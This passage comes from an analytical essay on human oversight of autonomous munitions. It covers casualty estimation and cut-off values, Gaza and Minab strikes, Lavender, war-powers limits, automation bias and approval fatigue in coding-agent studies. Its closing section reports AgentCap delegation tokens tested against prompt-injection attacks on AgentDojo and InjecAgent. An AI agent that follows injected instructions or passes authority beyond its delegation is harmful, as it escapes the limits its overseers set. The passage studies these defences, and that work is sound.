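The casualty factor is 1 near the explosion and 0.25 for some people indoors farther away. The number of people comes from regional tables with separate values for day and night. Suppose a two-storey house beside a radar has 1,500 square feet of floor space, the weapon affects a quarter of it, and the table gives four people per 1,000 square feet at night. With a casualty factor of 1, the estimate is

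1,500 × 0.25 × 0.004 × 1 = 1.5

Under an earlier edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), analysts round the total up, in this case to two casualties. US estimates include the injured, while the invented order counts only deaths, but the order would permit the attack even if both casualties were deaths. If the family had taken in relatives, doubling the number of people asleep in the house, a correct estimate would be three and the order would forbid the attack. The munition would still calculate two unless someone had updated the table.

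The method leaves out people whose presence nobody can predict, such as pedestrians and drivers on a road. The refugees who enter the box at 03:00 would therefore add nothing to an estimate prepared before 02:00. The method also leaves out weapon malfunctions and secondary explosions, such as those of stored ammunition. Analysts must never present the result as a precise "casualty count".

Certified analysts normally do this work in an operations centre. Aircrews and forward observers can make quicker field estimates, which the 2015 instruction calls a degraded mode. A jammed munition can't get an estimate from either group. Planners could instead prepare a map before launch by dividing the box into 800,000 squares of 10 by 10 m and storing an estimate for a strike in each. The munition would use the highest estimate within its possible position error.

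Such a map could include only information that remains valid after launch. If analysts lower the estimate for a house because a surveillance drone saw the family leave, the US method treats the lower figure as valid only while someone keeps watching the house. Once the munitions are operating autonomously, they should use the standard figure again.

### The cut-off value

US commanders compared an attack's estimated civilian casualties with a *non-combatant cut-off value*, the number above which a higher authority had to approve the attack. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel, told Defense Daily that the idea came from a failed attempt to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar on 7 October 2001. An armed drone had found Omar in Kandahar, but a military lawyer stopped the strike because four people near him might have been civilians. Some months later, US Central Command held a conference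 to set casualty limits in advance. By this account, commanders adopted the cut-off partly so that lawyers could not stop attacks that stayed below it.

The civilian casualty threshold in Iraq in 2003 was 30, according to documents released by WikiLeaks and cited by Crawford (2016). Human Rights Watch writes that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reportedly had to authorize any target with an estimate of more than thirty. Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing up to 29 civilians...* quotes a different rule from Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon intelligence analyst, who said that planners could accept up to 29 civilian deaths in a strike on Saddam Hussein but had to ask Rumsfeld or President Bush at 30. The accounts therefore disagree about whether an estimate of exactly 30 required approval. A human planner could ask a superior, but whoever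 writes an authorization token has to specify whether the limit itself is allowed.

The US could still approve an attack whose expected civilian toll exceeded the cut-off. A former official quoted in BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* described tiers in which a higher expected toll required approval from a more senior commander. The invented order, by contrast, forbids any attack above its limit.

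Officials later varied the number by country and target. Gersten recalls that it was 30 for Osama bin Laden and usually zero for a low-level commander. Defense Daily reports that it was zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration. However, Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) describes several areas where up to 10 casualties were permitted by April 2016. In an opinion article, McDonell (2017) attributes the regional differences to politics. The limit in Afghanistan was zero because civilian deaths damaged relations with the Afghan government.

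The Cipher Brief reports that in December 2016 the US commander of the war against Islamic State gained the power to delegate approval of certain strikes to lower levels.

It is unclear how much scrutiny requests above the cut-off received. Gersten says that whenever he asked General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, for a value of 15, Austin told him to do what he thought best. The journalist Andrew Cockburn, cited by Business Insider, reports that officials almost always granted permission for strikes on high-value targets. Officers may have asked only when they had a strong case, which would explain the high approval rate. But if a superior always defers to the officer who asks, requiring approval adds little independent judgment.

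The Pentagon removed the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018, saying it had not found the numbers "effective or useful". Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch argues that setting a number at least forces commanders to discuss acceptable harm before a campaign begins. Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, told Defense Daily that lower limits led to better outcomes for civilians, though the article gives no figures to support this.

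### The Israeli order of October 2023

A New York Times investigation published on 26 December 2024 reported that immediately after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the Israeli military let mid-ranking officers order strikes in Gaza that risked killing up to 20 civilians (GMA News, *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza assault*). Officers could now attack rank-and-file fighters at home among relatives and neighbours, instead of only when the fighters were alone outside. The newspaper interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who helped select and vet targets. According to Common Dreams, the investigation built on earlier reporting by +972 Magazine and Haaretz.

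The Israeli figure is lower than the American figure of 30 from 2003, but the two are not directly comparable. Strikes that reached the US figure went to the defense secretary or president for a decision, while the Israeli figure was the most a mid-ranking officer could approve. According to Gersten, US forces later reserved high limits for leaders such as bin Laden and usually allowed no expected civilian casualties for a low-level commander. The Israeli order reportedly allowed up to 20 for an ordinary fighter, though an officer could still refuse a strike below the limit.

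The newspaper's *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* uses Airwars data to show the effect of the change, citing 136 documented strikes that each killed at least 15 people. These figures show that strikes with high tolls were frequent, but they cannot separate the effect of the order from other causes, such as the number of bombs dropped and population density.

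The army acknowledged the change but maintained that its methods had consistently complied with the law, according to Country News' *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war*. The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7, fueling high death toll* reports that the army also pointed out that Hamas embeds itself among civilians. The army did not address the figure of 20 in this reply.

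Nukta reports that the military used a "crude statistical model" to assess the risk to civilians. If the model underestimated deaths, strikes that it put within the limit of 20 could have killed many more people. The Forward describes one strike, made without warning, that killed a senior Palestinian Islamic Jihad commander and 20 members of his extended family. The army may have applied a different limit because he was a senior commander, so the match with the figure of 20 could be a coincidence.

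### Limits per attack and in total

A limit on each attack does not restrict the number of attacks. A hundred strikes, each expected to kill 20 civilians, would have an expected toll of 2,000 without any officer exceeding the limit. The invented order also caps the number of attacks, so the forecast total cannot exceed 16 deaths in one night if the munitions keep a correct count. But a commander who signed the same order on 30 nights would accept up to 480 forecast deaths.

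What the order permits also depends on what counts as one attack. Suppose a radar site has three vehicles, and destroying each one takes a dive with an estimated civilian toll of two. The order would forbid this as a single attack with a toll of six but permit it as three separate attacks. Adding the estimates can overstate the harm, because all three dives might endanger the same two people.

A cap on deaths for the whole night, such as the six suggested earlier, would remove the incentive to split attacks. But three early attacks on unimportant radars could use it up and leave no allowance for a dangerous radar near the aircraft's route.

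Errors in casualty estimates change the real limit on civilian deaths. If the true toll is always twice the estimate, a limit of two estimated deaths per attack allows four actual deaths, or 32 over eight attacks. A commander who knew this could restore the intended limit by lowering the permitted estimate to one.

Even estimates that are correct on average can be too low for the attacks that go ahead. Suppose each of 90 possible attacks would kill three civilians. The software estimates two deaths for 30 of them, three for another 30 and four for the rest. The average estimate is three, so a test of all 90 would find no bias. But the order permits only the 30 attacks with an estimate of two, each of which would kill three civilians.

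An average can also conceal a small chance of a disaster. Suppose an attack has a 10 per cent chance of killing 20 people and would otherwise kill nobody. Its expected toll is two, so it passes. If the munitions made eight such attacks, the chance that at least one killed 20 people would be

1 − 0.9⁸ = 0.57

or 57 per cent. The order could exclude these attacks with a second limit on the worst plausible toll.

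### Comparing estimates with actual deaths

There appear to be no public figures for how closely US estimates of civilian deaths match actual deaths. A Pentagon spokesman told Defense Daily that so many factors affect civilian casualties that it is generally not practical to measure the effectiveness of one estimation tool. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed, saying such measurements were needed because predicted and actual outcomes differed.

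Garlasco said the military never checked its predictions against actual deaths because it had stopped investigating on the ground in 2015. He added that planners had used old census figures for Iraq in 2003. Checking predictions could correct errors in either direction, and would let commanders use more force where estimates had been too high. But it would need reliable counts, because estimates that are too low will seem accurate if the official count is also too low. According to Crawford, the United States reportedly acknowledged 15 civilian deaths in January 2016 from its strikes against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, a number that others disputed.

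On 17 March 2017, US forces bombed a building in Mosul to kill two snipers on its second floor. The Pentagon concluded that the bomb had set off explosives planted by Islamic State, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. The general who approved the attack did not know that civilians were inside, and the investigating officer wrote that the general would have refused if he had known. The US method for estimating civilian casualties does not include secondary explosions, so a munition using it would not have accounted for the explosives, even if it had counted the people in the building correctly.

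### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers had died, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children.

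The school stood beside a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images from 2013 showed both in one compound, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, an analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Officers preparing the strike never received the warning.

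CNN reported in July that the targeting platform had displayed alerts about old records, but that commanders set them aside to move quickly. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that much of the data on the war's first targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first, leaving many fixed sites unverified. CNN also linked the school strike to staff cuts that had reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one.

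In September the Washington Post reported that Pentagon investigators blamed outdated intelligence, old satellite images and excessive reliance on AI-assisted targeting. Central Command staff had apparently expected Palantir's Maven Smart System software to identify outdated or inconsistent data. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

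No public account gives the casualty estimate for the strike. If the database still listed the school as part of the base, an analyst would not have included a school in the estimate. Even a limit of zero civilian casualties might then have permitted the attack.

In 2015, Joint Chiefs of Staff rules required an analyst without imagery less than 90 days old to tell the commander about the additional risk. The commander could still go ahead with the attack. A token could instead make recent imagery a condition, so that the weapon would not attack without it. This would help only if commanders in a hurry could not leave the condition out of the order.

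| Condition in the order | What a computer can check | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated toll of at most two | the estimate is two or lower | relatives staying in a nearby house |
| Imagery less than 90 days old | the date of the image | a new fence that nobody noticed |
| Approval by a certified analyst | the analyst's signature | a warning stored in another database |
| Total estimated toll of at most six | the attacks it knows about | attacks by munitions that have lost contact |

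A recent date on an image does not prove that anyone examined it. At Minab, the fence had been visible for about ten years. In the invented mission, analysts would probably update the radars' positions first because the radars can move. Their records of the fixed houses nearby might be much older.

### Proportionality and the value of a target

Under the proportionality rule in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, commanders must weigh the civilian harm they expect from an attack against its expected military advantage. A fixed casualty threshold accounts only for the harm. Twenty civilian deaths might be lawful in an attack on an extremely important target, while one could be excessive if the target hardly mattered. Gersten criticises the threshold as an attempt to quantify a judgment that commanders should make themselves.

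Defenders of a ceiling can reply that it adds to the legal test, so it can rule out an attack that the law would allow but can never justify a disproportionate one. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff described the estimation method as a way to apply policy restrictions that go beyond the law, and said that it does not change any commander's legal duties. The fifth question also separates whether the harm is excessive from whether a higher commander must decide.

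This is a good reply as long as someone also weighs the harm against the value of each attack. In an operations centre, a commander can do that shortly before the strike. In the hypothetical mission, nobody does it after launch, so every attack on a radar within the limits goes ahead. The ceiling then replaces the test, unless the commander weighed harm against value for every radar in the box before signing.

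David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told Defense Daily that limiting expected civilian deaths to zero went far beyond what the law requires and prolonged the war against Islamic State, giving the group more time to commit atrocities. He gives no estimate of how many people died because of the delay. His experience suggests that commanders can sometimes reduce the harm without giving up the target. When Iraqi forces placed air-defence missiles beside mosques, he had his aircraft carry 500-pound bombs filled with concrete instead of explosives.

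The commander in the hypothetical mission could match the permitted harm more closely to each target's value. The order might allow up to two estimated civilian casualties for modern radars near the aircraft's route and none for all other radars. The munitions would have to distinguish radar models reliably, but they could apply the rule without a radio link.

The limit could also change with time. If the aircraft were due to finish crossing the box at 04:30, the limit could fall to zero then, because destroying a radar would no longer protect them. But if the pilots cancelled their flight at 03:00, a munition that had lost contact would still operate under the limit of two deaths per attack until 04:30.

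## Lavender, the 2001 war authorization and how approvals widen

Many of the limits described so far depend on a person's approval, which is worth little if that person sees almost nothing or approves far too much. Israeli officers using a system called Lavender reportedly had the first problem, and the US Congress had the second when it authorized war in September 2001.

### Twenty seconds a name

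In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of Lavender in +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to their account, as summarized by Fortune (2024), Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many of a militant's characteristics they matched. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list held as many as 37,000 names. The officers said that Israeli intelligence knew the system was only 90 per cent accurate.

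According to a passage quoted in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's target lists without examining the raw intelligence. One source described the human role as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to check that the target was male. These officers also worked under casualty limits that the army had loosened in October 2023.

Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, so ten officers could get through the whole list in three working days. If a tenth of the names were wrong, the list included 3,700 people who were not militants. The 10 per cent presumably refers to names on the list, since a system that wrongly marked a tenth of Gaza's more than two million people would have listed over 200,000. Checking only a target's sex would correct few of these errors. If a quarter of the wrongly listed people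 were women and the officers caught every one, the error rate would fall from 10 per cent to 7.7 per cent.

The Israeli army rejected this account. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, quotes the Israeli army as describing Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and calling the figures "baseless in fact". Under Israeli army rules, analysts "must conduct independent examinations" of targets, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Fortune could not verify what the officers said. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) think the claim about seconds is likely wrong. Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, they attribute the use of Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept.

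The claim of 20-second checks therefore remains unproven, although reviewers may not have followed a rule requiring independent examination. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the most important human decision was where to set the cut-off score. A commander who lowered it from, say, 90 to 80 might add thousands of people to the list with that one decision. A reviewer who then checked each name against the lower standard would approve most of them, however long each check took.

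The Cove argues that an army needs a written procedure for such approvals whether its reviewers have 20 seconds or 200. An army does need one, but the extra time still matters a great deal, because in 200 seconds an officer can open a file and find a reason to disagree.

### A law with no end date

Congress passed the Authorization for Use of Military Force on 14 September 2001, three days after the attacks on New York and Washington. The vote was 98 to 0 in the Senate and 420 to 1 in the House. The law lets the president use force against the "nations, organizations, or persons he determines" carried out or aided the attacks, or harboured those who did. It names no enemy or country and has no end date.

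The law requires a connection with the attacks, which is a real limit, but it lets the president decide who meets that requirement, much as the munitions' software determines which objects count as radars.

The 2001 authorization plainly covered al-Qaeda and the Taliban, who had sheltered al-Qaeda in Afghanistan. Government lawyers then extended it to "associated forces", a phrase that does not appear in the text. The lawyers used the phrase to mean organized armed groups that had joined al-Qaeda's fight against the United States or its coalition partners. Congress later used the same phrase in a law about detention.

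In 2014 the Obama administration applied the 2001 authorization to Islamic State. The group had grown out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, but al-Qaeda had disowned it that February, and the two were fighting each other in Syria. The administration argued that the authorization already covered the group and that a dispute between its leaders and al-Qaeda's did not change that. By the end of 2016 the government also considered all of al-Shabaab, a Somali group that emerged several years after the 2001 vote, to be covered, and was using force under the authorization in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Yemen, Somalia and Libya.

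There was a serious argument for each extension. Armed groups split, merge and change their names, and an authorization that lapsed whenever they did would be easy to escape. Congress also kept funding the operations. But a member who voted in 2001 to pursue the planners of the attacks had not expressed a view on a Somali group that did not yet exist. Members who later objected needed a new law to repeal the authorization, and probably a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto. Without such a law, the authority continued, as Eisenhower's advance orders had when his successors left them in force.

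The 2001 authorization widened because officials changed what its words covered, although no president altered the text. A digital signature cannot prevent this kind of change. In the invented mission, a software update might cause the munitions to classify a radar's generator truck as an "air-defence radar". They could then attack the truck under the same signed order. The digest of tested software described earlier would block that update until someone signed a new order, but it would not help if the commander had approved the broader definition without noticing.

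### The sixty-day clock

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 limits how long a president can keep forces in hostilities without Congress's approval. As JURIST's *The 60-Day Clock Is Still Running* (2026) explains, the president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities or imminent hostilities. If Congress does not authorize the operation within 60 days, the president must end it. The president can seek another 30 days for "unavoidable military necessity" while withdrawing forces (Bangor Daily News, 2026). Congress can therefore stop a war by not acting, but the 2001 authorization removed this time limit for the operations it covers, because it counts as the approval the resolution requires.

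Presidents have found several ways around the 60-day deadline. In 1999 the bombing of Yugoslavia lasted 78 days, and President Clinton's lawyers argued that Congress had authorized it by voting money for it. In 2011 the Obama administration continued its air operations in Libya past day 60, arguing that they were too limited to be "hostilities" because there were no US ground troops and little risk of American casualties. By the same reasoning, a government could use twelve uncrewed munitions for months and claim that the 60-day period had never started, because the munitions put no American in danger.

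The Trump administration offered another reading of the law in 2026. The war with Iran began on 28 February. The president notified Congress on 2 March, which put the deadline at 1 May, according to CBS News' *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"*. He ordered a ceasefire on 7 April. The day before the deadline, Defense Secretary Hegseth told a congressional hearing that the clock "pauses or stops" in a ceasefire, PBS News reports. On 1 May the president wrote to Congress that the hostilities had "terminated".

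By 7 April, 36 of the 60 days had passed. If the ceasefire paused the clock, the president would have 24 days left when fighting resumed. If the hostilities had terminated, new fighting would start a new 60-day period. Axios' *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026) describes the letter as effectively resetting the clock. On that reading, a president could fight for 59 days, declare a ceasefire, and begin again without ever needing a vote.

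The president's letter stated that US forces and Iran had not exchanged fire since 7 April. A law about hostilities should presumably stop applying once a war is really over, but the US Navy was still blockading Iran, which Democrats said was a hostile act. Lawfare (2026) notes that the administration had not ended its operations in the region. JURIST argues that a ceasefire leaves forces in at least imminent hostilities, and Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) also rejects the administration's argument. The critics have the better case because the blockade was still in place. They still had no simple way to enforce the deadline, because the president, whose authority was expiring, also decided whether it had expired.

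The deadline in the hypothetical mission is harder to reinterpret. If the munitions find nothing between 03:00 and 04:00, the commander cannot claim that this hour did not count and let them continue until 07:00, because the checking computer only compares the time with 06:00. But the commander could resend the old order with new hours, and if that took one click, the deadline would limit the mission little more than a legal clock that can be reset.

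### When people accept a machine's advice

Automation bias can make a person follow a machine's wrong advice, or fail to act because the machine gave no alert. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both in a survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they judged ten images of partly hidden aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser was fully tested or still in training.

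People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The advice was right or wrong at random, so it should have contradicted about half of the first answers, and people therefore gave way in at most 46 per cent of the disagreements. Participants with the least background in AI switched after advice from an AI about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. People who got every practice round right also switched less than those who got them all wrong.

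These switching rates include people who sensibly accepted a correction. Kahn and colleagues separated sensible switches from mistaken ones in a later experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. In easier rounds where the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, including rounds where the AI was right, cadets followed wrong advice 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for members of the public of similar age and education. When the researchers considered only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for other differences, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

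The cadets' training may explain the difference, although the experiment could not establish that. Cadets and the public both rejected a correct answer from the AI in about 45 per cent of the rounds. An officer at the invented mission's gate might therefore reject many genuine radars as well as approve some mistakes.

These participants were identifying aircraft in a short survey, not approving an attack, and nobody would die if they were wrong. They also gave their own answer before seeing the machine's, whereas a duty officer who receives an image already labelled "air-defence radar" has no earlier answer to defend. Ten rounds are also too few to show how people behave after hours of routine approvals. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, so better recognition software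 could make the officer less alert.

### Approvals that become routine

Coding agents offer evidence about how approvals change over longer periods. These programs write and run software for a user, and many ask permission before each command. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses the use of Claude Code, a coding agent the company sells. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

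Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic infers that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed. But people who reach 750 sessions are probably enthusiasts and may have trusted the agent more from the start. Military operators would also need a working communications link to supervise a system this way.

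Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later experiment that measured attention directly. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests.

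Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also working on somebody else's project in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. A duty officer who knows that people may die should be more attentive. The decline within a session is still a warning, since it occurred among professionals who knew that someone was evaluating them.

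### Twenty-five seconds a case

Suppose the invented mission's 500 m gate makes each of the twelve munitions refer one case every five minutes, and one duty officer handles them all. The officer then has 25 seconds for each case. A careful review takes two minutes, as assumed earlier, so an officer who reviewed each case carefully would finish 30 of the 144 cases that arrived in the first hour and have 114 waiting.

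Even 25 seconds is too generous, because cases do not arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and the officer takes exactly s seconds over each, a standard formula gives the average wait before a review begins:

wait = ρs / (2(1 − ρ)), where ρ = s / 25

The average wait is 40 seconds if the officer spends 20 seconds on each case, but it rises to 288 seconds if the officer spends 24. A mobile radar may have left by then. The officer can shorten the queue only by spending less time on each case.

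The Cove describes an imaginary Australian commander who has 90 seconds to approve a strike recommended by an ally's AI system, including 30 seconds for legal advice. It proposes that the legal officer ask five questions, such as whether the target is lawful based on evidence independent of the AI. At 25 seconds per case, each question would get five seconds. Giving every case the full 90 seconds would take four officers.

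| Arrangement | Cases an hour | Time for each case |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 144 | 25 seconds |
| Two officers who share the cases | 144 | 50 seconds |
| Two officers who must both approve every case | 144 | 25 seconds each |
| One officer, with attacks within 450 m of a site forbidden | 27 | 132 seconds |
| One officer, after software merges nine repeats in ten | 14 | 250 seconds |

The Cove also suggests a second approver for the riskiest strikes. If two officers each caught 13.6 per cent of bad cases, as the coding testers did, and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch about 25 per cent. They would catch fewer if the second officer could see that the first had approved.

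### Fewer cases and stricter rules

Reducing the number of cases referred to the officer helps more than adding approvers, but the order must then specify what happens in the cases that are no longer referred. Letting the munitions attack in those cases would reduce the officer's workload by giving the weapons more freedom. It is safer to forbid attacks in part of the area where approval is required. A 450 m circle covers 81 per cent of the area of a 500 m circle, so if radars are spread evenly, forbidding attacks inside the smaller circle would remove about 81 per cent of the referrals and give the officer just over two minutes for each one left. However, the enemy could then park its radars inside that circle, where no munition could attack them even with approval.

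Many referrals would also be repeats. In the earlier example, the recognition software flagged about 29 objects in the whole box. Ten listed sites would put a tenth of the box under human referral, so about three objects would account for the 576 referrals the munitions would send in four hours. The officer's station could group reports of the same object by its coordinates. A refusal could stand for the rest of the night, but an approval should expire within minutes, because a bus may stop beside the radar after the officer has looked.

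### Planted cases and refusal rates

Headquarters could check whether officers are paying attention by slipping in test cases with known answers, as in the coding study. The station would have to withhold the signed approval for these cases, so that a wrong answer could never release a weapon. Some tests should show genuine radars that are safe to attack, because otherwise an officer who refused everything would get a perfect score.

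One night of tests gives too few results to distinguish a vigilant officer from a careless one. With three planted images of civilian vehicles, an officer who catches 5 per cent of such cases will miss all three 86 per cent of the time, but an officer who catches half will also miss all three 12.5 per cent of the time. After 30 tests, the first officer would typically have caught one or two and the second about 15. Officers who know about the tests might dismiss a strange but real case as another exercise, though refusing it would usually do less harm than approving it.

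Refusal rates are easier to collect but less informative to an outsider. Anthropic reports that users approve 97 per cent of single permission requests, but most requests are harmless, so careful users would also approve nearly all of them. Suppose that 4 of 200 referred attacks are mistakes. An officer who finds and refuses all four approves 98 per cent, the same rate as an officer who refuses four at random and probably misses every mistake. If headquarters demanded a higher refusal rate, the second officer could comply by refusing more attacks without reviewing any of them.

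Publishing the rates would still let legislators notice a unit that had approved thousands of attacks and refused none. They could then ask for its results on planted cases. An army would resist publishing either figure during a war because an enemy might learn which disguises work, but it could give both to an auditor or release them later.

### Renewal and expiry

Requiring renewal adds judgment only if the person renewing has to reconsider the decision. Presidents must renew a national emergency every year or it lapses, and for more than two decades they have renewed the one declared in September 2001. If Congress had to renew its war authorization every two years, members might also come to renew it routinely. The vote would at least give opponents a regular chance to end the authorization with a simple majority, without having to override a veto.

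The hourly confirmation suggested earlier for the hypothetical mission should require more than a click. The officer could have to submit an image taken since the last confirmation, the number of attacks so far and a sentence on why the remaining radars still matter. Software can check that the image is new and that the sentence differs from the previous one, but it cannot judge whether the reason is good. A different officer should therefore confirm the order at least once, ideally someone who did not plan the mission and has no stake in defending it.

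Expiry by default is the simplest of these remedies because it works even when everyone is busy or has forgotten the order. The expiry should depend on a fact that the person who wants more time cannot reinterpret, such as a specific date and hour, and not on a condition like "until hostilities end." But a useful mission will sometimes stop because nobody renewed the order before it expired, and commanders who have lost a strike that way will ask for longer orders next time.

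### One careful approval

Much of this evidence supports the earlier argument that one careful order can involve more judgment than many hurried approvals. Six planners who work for two hours before launch spend twelve person-hours on the order, while the lone officer has four hours for 576 cases. The coding data also support it, since users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3 per cent of its individual requests.

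That comparison is suggestive, but people may reject a plan because they prefer another method, without noticing any danger. A single approval can also be hasty. Congress spent three days on the 2001 authorization, and the Israeli army, if +972's sources are right, gave one sweeping approval to lists of thousands of people. Neither could have examined everyone its approval would eventually cover.

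The commander of the hypothetical mission is in a better position because the mission is limited to one box, one night and at most eight attacks. The planners can check every hospital and most of the houses in advance. They can't foresee that a bus will later park beside a radar, but the officer reviewing referrals at the gate might see it. Careful planning makes that more likely. If better rules and the merging of repeated referrals cut the number from 144 an hour to 14, the officer has about four minutes to study each image.

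## AI commanders that pass authority to other machines

In the invented mission so far, people have prepared the order and loaded it into the munitions. An AI command program could do part of this work during the flight. It would hold the signed order, divide the twelve munitions into three groups of four, send each group to a different part of the box and give each group a share of the commander's authority. A person might struggle to do this at night over a poor connection. But the commander would have chosen only the first recipient of that authority, and software would choose the rest.

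*Redelegation* means passing on part of an authority one has received. Software companies and universities do most of the technical work on redelegation between machines. Their AI agents already hand tasks such as research or bookings to other agents.

### Delegation tokens

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) sets out rules for AI agents that pass authority to other agents. It proposes "delegation capability tokens", based on macaroons or Biscuit, which let an agent add restrictions, called caveats, to its own access to a service before handing that access on. In the paper's example, the recipient may only read one project folder on Google Drive. The recipient can add more caveats and pass the token to another agent.

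Under their rules, an agent may pass on only the permissions that the smaller task requires, never all of its own. They also suggest separate permissions that govern what an agent may grant to others. For example, a munition might be able to recognize and attack a radar but unable to judge whether another munition's sensors work. It could then be permitted to attack but not to redelegate.

The paper is a proposal and reports no tests. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, notes that DeepMind's tokens have no published protocol or implementation.

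### AgentCap's rule

Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe a working system with a rule that a computer can check. Each token names an action a, a resource r, a budget b (the number of permitted calls) and an expiry time e. Delegation also has a remaining depth d, the number of further times that holders may pass the authority down. A child token is valid only if

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d

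where the marked letters belong to the child. The child keeps the same action and resource, has no larger budget and no later expiry, and has a strictly smaller remaining depth.

The fifth condition limits how many times authority can be transferred. Depth is a whole number that cannot fall below zero, and each transfer lowers it by at least one, so authority that starts with depth d can pass through at most d transfers. The other four conditions allow a program to pass on an exact copy of its authority, so without the fifth, two programs could hand the same authority back and forth until it expired.

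In the invented mission, a valid chain might look like this:

| Holder | Attacks | Expiry | Remaining depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command program | 8 | 06:00 | 2 |
| Group controller | 3 | 05:00 | 1 |
| Munition | 1 | 05:00 | 0 |

The munition can attack one radar but cannot authorize another machine. Before it attacks, its checking computer traces the munition's token back to the original order. At each step, it checks the signature, the five conditions and whether anyone has cancelled the token. If the commander has cancelled the command program's authority, every token issued under it fails the check, although a jammed munition would not receive the cancellation.

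The rule does not let a child token cover a smaller area than its parent. If the resource is "the box", a child token must cover the whole box, so the command program cannot confine one group to the northern third. A macaroon would allow that restriction, and Tomašev and colleagues would require it if the group's task lay only in the north. Planners could issue a separate original token for each part of the box, or engineers could change the condition so that the child's area only had to lie inside the parent's.

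A depth limit restricts the length of a delegation chain but not how many machines each holder can pass authority to. If every holder passes authority to ten others, a depth of two produces 110 new tokens and a depth of three produces 1,110. An order that lets machines redelegate should therefore list the machines that may receive authority, or at least limit their number.

### What the tests covered

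Suresh and Gao mainly tested AgentCap against prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text an agent reads, such as an email. They ran two OpenAI models on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks with 949 attacks, and on InjecAgent, which has 1,054 attacks.

| Model and test set | Successful attacks without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 45.6% | 5.1% |
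| GPT-5.4, AgentDojo | 33.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, InjecAgent | 23.2% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.4, InjecAgent | 12.0% | 0% |

The agents also completed fewer ordinary tasks, by 3 to 12 percentage points. Each figure comes from a single run under policies that the researchers wrote themselves, though they finalized them before the run. Some of the remaining attacks succeeded because a policy had left a sensitive field unprotected. A commander's staff could make the same kind of mistake by forgetting a caveat.

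Only a few smaller trials tested delegation. AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to enlarge delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. This is encouraging, but nine attempts chosen by the system's designers are weak evidence that it would stop a determined enemy. Checking a three-level delegation chain took about 0.15 milliseconds, so speed is not an obstacle.

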